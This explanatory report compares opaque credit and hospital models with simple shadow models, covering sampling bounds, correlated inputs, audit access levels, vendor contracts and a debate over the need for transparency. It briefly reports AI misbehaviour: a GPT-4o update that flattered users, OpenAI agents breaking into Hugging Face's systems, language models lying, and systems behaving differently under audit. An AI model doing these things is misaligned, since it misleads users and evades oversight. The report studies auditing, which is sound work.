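It also suggests that if the lender is worried about self-employed borrowers, its mimic should include the inputs that best identify them, such as irregular deposits or business expenses, even if these add little to the mimic's overall accuracy. A mimic that reproduces 95% of the variation in the scores could still leave out the few inputs that matter for this group.

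If a vendor and a customer serve different populations, but each kind of person has the same risk in both, a fully flexible model can suit both populations while a simple one may not. The weights in a simple formula partly make up for inputs that it leaves out, and the right adjustment depends on who is in the data. A simple score that a hospital borrows from elsewhere may therefore diverge from the opaque model only because the hospital has a different mix of patients. The hospital should refit the score on local records before it questions the opaque model.

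The test doesn't show that a mimic would catch a fault in practice. The researchers built the lender's model themselves, knew exactly how the regulator's aims differed, and could impose the required weights. A lender using a vendor's model may not know what to look for and can't make the vendor change the weights. Even a regulator that dictates the description leaves the remainder to the lender, and a fault there would not appear in the description.

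### Why language models are harder to compare

Some institutions may ask a language model to assess an application or a patient's notes directly. A simple model would be a useful check, particularly in US banks, where the main model risk guidance excludes generative AI. But comparing a simple model with a language model is harder than comparing two scoring formulas.

The first difficulty is that the models may receive different inputs. A language model can read a borrower's letter explaining a missed payment, while a scorecard receives only the number of missed payments. If they disagree, the letter may be the reason. To separate the letter's effect from other differences between the models, the lender can first give the language model only the scorecard's inputs, in a fixed template, and compare the decisions. It can then add the letter and see which decisions change. Those cases are worth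 reviewing closely, because the letter may contain relevant facts or just persuasive wording.

The second difficulty is that a language model can give different answers to the same question. If it approves an applicant in 80% of runs, two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A single run will differ from the model's usual answer 20% of the time, but the majority of five independent runs will differ only about 6% of the time. The lender should compare these majority answers with the scorecard and report the variation between runs separately, because an applicant who gets only one run faces all of that variation. Repeated runs can't correct a bias that affects every answer. The lender can look for such a bias by changing "self-employed" to "employee" in the template and running the same applications again.

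A third problem is that the language model's outputs can change when the vendor releases a new version, as with any vendor's model, and also when staff reword the instructions. The lender should therefore record both the version and the instructions, and rerun its fixed set of test applications when either changes. It also needs to check that any probabilities the language model gives are well calibrated before treating them like the scorecard's.

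### GPT-4o and programming problems

Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, show how easily such a comparison can be unequal. They asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model from May 2024, to label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as Easy, Medium or Hard, and compared it with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. GPT-4o agreed with the site's labels 38% of the time and LightGBM 86% of the time.

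GPT-4o did badly. It labelled 321 of the 385 Hard problems as Easy. At least 720 of the other 1,440 problems must have shared a label, so giving every problem that label would have been right at least 39% of the time.

But the two models didn't receive the same information. LightGBM had each problem's text, its limits on input size and its acceptance rate, which is the share of submitted solutions that succeed. Tabib and Deedar removed or reworded the numbers for GPT-4o. LightGBM relied heavily on these numbers. Tabib and Deedar conclude that GPT-4o often overlooks them, but it never received them. LightGBM also trained on labelled examples from the site, while GPT-4o labelled each problem once, from instructions alone.

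A second test avoided some of these problems. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write 385 Hard problems and then label them. It labelled 384 as Medium and one as Hard. The test can't show whether GPT-4o failed to write hard problems or its labels were unreliable, but it exposed an inconsistency without using a simple model. A lender could run a similar test by asking a language model to write clearly risky applications and then assess them.

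This study is weak evidence about credit or medicine. Nothing important depended on the labels, GPT-4o is now several generations old, and boosted trees aren't a readable shadow model, even with a separate tool to estimate each input's influence. The simple model performed better with more information, and the comparison didn't isolate the cause of GPT-4o's errors. The study's proposal to combine the two approaches is more useful. A language model could extract facts from free text, such as the date a business opened, for a readable model to use in its score. The lender's staff could check a sample of these facts against the original documents, which is much easier than checking a language model's overall judgement of risk.

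### From better predictions to better decisions

None of these studies tested whether staff made better decisions because they had a shadow model. The pneumonia project comes closest, since a readable rule led researchers to reject a neural network, but nobody measured how many patients this saved. The hospital and credit studies compare the accuracy of predictions, and more accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to better care or lending.

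Even for ordinary early warning scores, evidence of benefit is limited. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) cites a systematic review that found only one trial randomising individual patients. In that trial, an early warning score made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care. Most other studies compared patients before and after a hospital introduced a score, so other changes in care could explain the results.

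A more accurate model may not benefit patients more. Edelson and colleagues mention a small Stanford University study in which patients whose Epic index crossed the alert threshold appeared less likely to need emergency escalation than those who stayed below it. The same index had performed worse than NEWS at Yale. How staff respond to an alert may matter more than a modest difference in AUC.

A hospital could test a shadow model by showing staff the opaque score for every patient and, for patients chosen at random, also a warning when NEWS disagrees. Deaths would be a better measure than transfers to intensive care, because a useful warning might itself cause a transfer. About 2.1% of the Yale patients died. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.9%, the trial would need roughly 77,000 patients in each group, which together is about two years of admissions at a system of Yale's size.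 It would need more patients if the hospital randomised whole wards to stop staff from applying what they learned from one group to the other.

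## What can a comparison not show without internal access?

The hospital and credit studies compared models by their outputs. This can show which model predicts better for people like those in the records, but not how an opaque model arrives at its scores or how it will score people unlike them. To find that out, a lender may need information from its vendor, and even the vendor can't answer every question.

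### Two rules that fit the same records

Suppose all 1,500 self-employed borrowers in the lender's file have irregular incomes and all 8,500 others have regular ones. Rule A flags self-employed borrowers, and Rule B flags borrowers with irregular incomes.

| Borrowers | Loans in the file | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, irregular income | 1,500 | Flag | Flag |
| Employee, regular income | 8,500 | No flag | No flag |
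| Employee, irregular income | 0 | No flag | Flag |
| Self-employed, regular income | 0 | Flag | No flag |

The rules agree on all 10,000 loans. Resampling wouldn't reveal a difference between them, because a bootstrap sample contains only borrowers already in the file. But if the lender starts lending to delivery drivers who are employees with variable hours, Rule A will flag none of them and Rule B will flag them all.

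More inputs make the problem worse. Twenty yes-or-no inputs can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways, so a file of 10,000 loans covers less than 1% of the combinations. A rule that fits the file perfectly could give either label to each remaining combination, so there are at least 2 to the power of 1,038,576 such rules. Most of them are absurd, but the lender can dismiss them only by assuming something about the model, such as that similar applicants get similar scores. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

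A correct assumption about the form of the vendor's model can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. If the lender knew that the score was a weighted sum of the 20 inputs, it could work out the formula with 21 queries. One would set every answer to "no", and each of the other 20 would change a single answer to "yes". If the score could also depend on pairs of inputs, the lender would need 211 queries. It can test the assumption on more combinations, but it can't be certain that the next one will fit.

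### Correlated inputs and faithful mimics

A mimic can reproduce every recorded score and still use the wrong input. Suppose the vendor's model takes 30 points off for self-employment and doesn't use irregular income. In the file above, a mimic that takes 30 points off for irregular income and doesn't use self-employment gives identical scores. So does one that takes off 15 points for each, or one that takes off 60 for self-employment and adds 30 for irregular income. The analysts' fitting software determines which version they get, and they could easily mistake that version for a discovery about the vendor's model.

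Inputs rarely overlap perfectly, but a strong overlap is nearly as troublesome. If 30 of the self-employed had regular incomes and 50 of the employees had irregular ones, only 80 of the 10,000 loans would help to separate the two inputs. In a linear mimic with just these inputs, the overlap multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by:

1 / (1 − r²)

Here r, the correlation between the inputs, is about 0.969, so the variance is about 16 times as large as it would be for uncorrelated inputs. The lender would need about 16 times as many loans to estimate the weights as well as it could if the inputs were uncorrelated. When an input is missing from the file, as many were for COMPAS, more records don't help.

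The mechanism matters a lot when a lender has to explain a refusal, though it may not if the lender only wants to predict scores for similar borrowers. US law requires creditors to give refused applicants specific reasons. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that this requirement applied equally to black-box algorithms, though it later withdrew that guidance. A lender that took its reasons from the wrong mimic might advise a self-employed applicant to wait for a steadier income, even though a steadier income would not change the vendor's score.

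With query access, the lender could settle this case by submitting the same application twice with only the employment status changed, but someone would first have to think of that comparison.

### What 3,000 matching cases prove

Suppose the analysts draw 3,000 recent applications at random and the two models give the same decision on every one. If the models disagree on a share d of all applications, the chance of finding no disagreement among n independent ones is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of d at which that chance falls to 5%:

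d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 applications, the bound is almost exactly 0.1%. If the disagreement rate were higher, the analysts would have found at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time. A lender that handles a million applications a year could still have about 1,000 disagreements among them. If the analysts had found one disagreement, the bound would have been about 0.16%.

The bound applies only to the population that the analysts sampled, and it is much weaker for small groups within it.

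| Group | Expected number in the sample | Upper bound if none disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Self-employed (15%) | 450 | 0.7% |
| A group making up 0.5% | 15 | 18% |
| A group making up 0.1% | 3 | 63% |
| A group that has not applied before | 0 | 100% |

The lender would need a random sample of about 600,000 applications to get a bound of 0.1% for a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants. It would do better to pick out 3,000 applications from that group, if it has that many. With query access it could also invent applications, but these may not resemble real ones.

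The cases must also be independent. If the 3,000 applications came through 300 brokers, each with its own way of filling in the form, disagreements might cluster by broker. In the worst case, the sample would count as only 300 independent cases, and the bound would be 1%.

A larger sample does not make up for a change in conditions. Even a large set of applications from a year of low unemployment provides little evidence of how the models would compare in a recession. People who test much more complicated systems have the same problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can learn much from their results about settings they didn't test.

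### From queries to parameters

Casper and colleagues call query access "black-box" access. "Grey-box" access adds some information about a model's inner workings, and "white-box" access lets the auditor see all of them. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as documentation, training data, source code and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the first three are cumulative but outside-the-box access is separate. A vendor could therefore describe its training data in full without revealing any of the model's parameters.

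A lender usually has little access to the internals of a model it gets from another firm. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys another firm's model typically has the logs and settings from its own use, but not the model's weights or training data. With the logs, the lender can measure how often two models disagree and, once outcomes are known, which predicts better.

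With query access, an auditor can also run experiments. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself. The paper goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, since a system may behave differently under audit than in use, as Gasser et al. (2026) warn in *AI's Measurement Trap*.

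Queries also can't show which part of a system produced a result. A vendor's product might combine a statistical model with a fixed rule that raises the risk score whenever an address fails a check. The lender would see the higher scores but not know whether the model or the rule caused them, so it wouldn't know what to ask the vendor to fix.

Documentation can answer such questions quickly. One line stating that the model treats blank business income as zero would have explained many of the lender's disputes before anyone resubmitted an application. Casper and colleagues add that knowing how a developer gathered its training data can suggest which biases to test for. But documentation can be out of date or imprecise. The company behind COMPAS, for example, dismissed a formula in its own guide as informal.

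The training data would show how many self-employed people the vendor's model was trained on and how many of them defaulted. It would also show whether the vendor had trained on the same loans the lender uses for testing. If so, the vendor's model would look more accurate than it is, and the lender might wrongly blame its own scorecard when the two models disagree.

Someone who can read a model's code and parameters can prove that the model does not use something, which no number of queries can do in general. A boosted-tree model is a long list of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. If none of the questions concerns employment status, and the code doesn't fold employment status into another input first, changing employment status can never change the score. Casper and colleagues give a looser example for language models. If nobody could tell from a model's internal activity whether a user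 was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to the user's politics than any set of test conversations could provide.

Their case for deeper access rests on a survey of research, much of it about neural networks. Some of the best white-box techniques search for inputs that make a system fail. They do this using gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input would affect the output. These techniques don't work directly on boosted trees, because the scores change in steps. A lender whose vendor uses boosted trees probably gains more from the documentation and the code than from the more advanced tools in the survey.

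### A test of what access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access directly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could access, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for the auditors to examine. In the task closest to the lender's, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. More access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone. A lender that wants to know whether the vendor's model gives self-employed people worse scores on average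 should therefore ask for more queries before it asks for parameters.

Access mattered more when the auditors had to judge whether a developer had reported a model's real answers. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made.

A third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors with 3,000 examples and no internal access had an average AUC of 0.90. With access to one internal layer, the average was 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to more layers added little. But when auditors with full access and all the data were tested on kinds of lies they had not trained on, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse, possibly because the auditors had learned details specific to their training examples.

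The classifiers in the first two tasks used only five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures won't apply to a credit model. The general result is more convincing because we can explain why the value of access depended on the question.

### When the supplier changes the model

What the lender learns from a model's outputs applies only to the version that produced them. If the vendor replaced its model after the first 2,000 of the 3,000 matching applications, only the last 1,000 are evidence about the new version, and the upper bound for that version is 0.3% rather than 0.1%.

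The supplier's own tests don't always catch a bad update. Konrad and colleagues cite an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025, after it had reached users.

The lender's monthly rerun of fixed test applications can miss small changes. If an update changes the decision on 1% of applications, a test of 300 randomly chosen applications has about a 5% chance of missing it. If the update changes only 0.1% of decisions, that chance rises to about 74%. Comparing exact scores instead of decisions works much better, because a retrained model is unlikely to give all 300 applicants the same scores as before. The lender should also include people from rare groups, since an update might affect only them.

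Exact scores can show that something changed, but only the vendor can explain what changed and why. The lender has to decide whether its old findings still hold. If the vendor doesn't explain the change, the safe course is to repeat the comparison.

### Trade secrets and contract terms

Vendors have real reasons for secrecy. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. It adds that testing for lending discrimination might require personal data about loan applicants. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI companies have become less open as competition has increased. Even without internal access, a customer with unlimited queries could train a copy of the model, so a contract may cap the number of queries.

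Auditors can check a model without taking possession of it. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which auditors write tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs them on the real ones. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes secure hardware that would let evaluators study a model's internal signals without seeing its raw parameters. The lender may need something simpler, such as an independent assessor who searches the vendor's trees for questions about employment status and reports only whether there are any.

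It is easiest to ask for these rights before signing. Besides the notice and testing rights that the OCC encourages banks to consider, a contract could require:

- a version number with every score
- a period in which the old and new versions both score the lender's applications
- the vendor's definition of default, its list of inputs and its treatment of blank fields
- permission to share test results with regulators and independent assessors

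The vendor could disclose the version number with almost no effort and without revealing secrets, so a refusal would be informative. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue more broadly that evaluation should be continuous and based on existing law, including procurement law, rather than a matter of occasional technical tests.

The terms of outsiders' access affect how much their findings are worth. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose what access they had and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation on weaker terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the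 main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Voluntary access can also fall short of what a company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors but says they don't provide the employee-level access that its chief executive had pledged.

### The case against relying on access

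Some researchers think demanding access is a mistake, or at least a distraction. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the access that AI companies have promised outside evaluators produce useful results. Konrad and colleagues argue more directly that whether an institution may use a model should not depend on understanding its internals, and they call the opposite view the "open-box fallacy".

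Their main analogy is with human experts. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Hospitals and regulators rely on exams, supervised practice, records of results, liability and the power to withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI. They list six conditions for each use of a model:

- a defined area of use
- outputs that someone can check independently
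- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing the model

All six are necessary, so excellent monitoring can't make up for the lack of an appeal. A model that everyone can read may still fail, for example if a court gives defendants no way to correct the model's inputs.

They also cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards from a language model's internal activity 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected them. Information inside a model therefore doesn't always show what the model will do, and finding a problem there doesn't mean anyone can fix it. The study covers only one setting and one kind of model, though. A boosted-tree model's behaviour follows much more closely from its parameters, because they determine each score by simple steps.

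Konrad and colleagues are right that full access would not make the lender's use of the model acceptable. But they think institutions can do without transparency when someone can independently check the outputs. Lenders and courts often can't check the outputs for the people they refuse or detain. In their illustrative ratings, Konrad and colleagues give criminal justice the lowest mark for monitoring, appeals, withdrawal and the strength of its checks. They note that in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, with limitations and cautions.

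Their argument also applies less to ordinary documentation than to detailed study of a model's mechanism. A lender can benefit from learning how the vendor defines default without understanding a model's 500 trees. Konrad and colleagues disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest, because the two papers address different questions. Casper and colleagues ask what an auditor can discover, while Konrad and colleagues ask what should authorise the use of a model.

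### What would explain the last 240 disputes?

The lender's investigation left 240 disputed loans to self-employed borrowers unexplained. Different questions about those loans need different kinds of evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Which model was right more often about these loans? | Recorded scores and outcomes |
| Would the vendor's model have labelled the same people differently as employees? | Queries |
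| Did the vendor train on businesses like theirs? | Documentation or training data from the vendor |
| Does the vendor's model use bank transactions that the scorecard lacks? | Documentation, which the code can confirm |
| Can employment status ever affect the score? | Code and parameters |
| How would these borrowers have repaid in a recession? | Outcomes from a recession |
| Should a careful trader pay for the defaults of others in the same trade? | A decision by the lender, within the law |

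The lender already has the answer to the first question, and it favours the vendor's model. But the lender would need the vendor's help to find out whether the model performs well because it uses bank transactions, which the lender could add to its own scorecard, or because of a pattern in the vendor's training data that might not last.

Neither the lender nor the vendor can answer the last two questions by inspecting the model. The parameters might show that irregular income takes 30 points off the score, but not whether it will predict default as well next year. The vendor can see every parameter, but unless the lender reports back, it won't know which of these borrowers repaid, or that a loan officer entered their monthly income as annual income.
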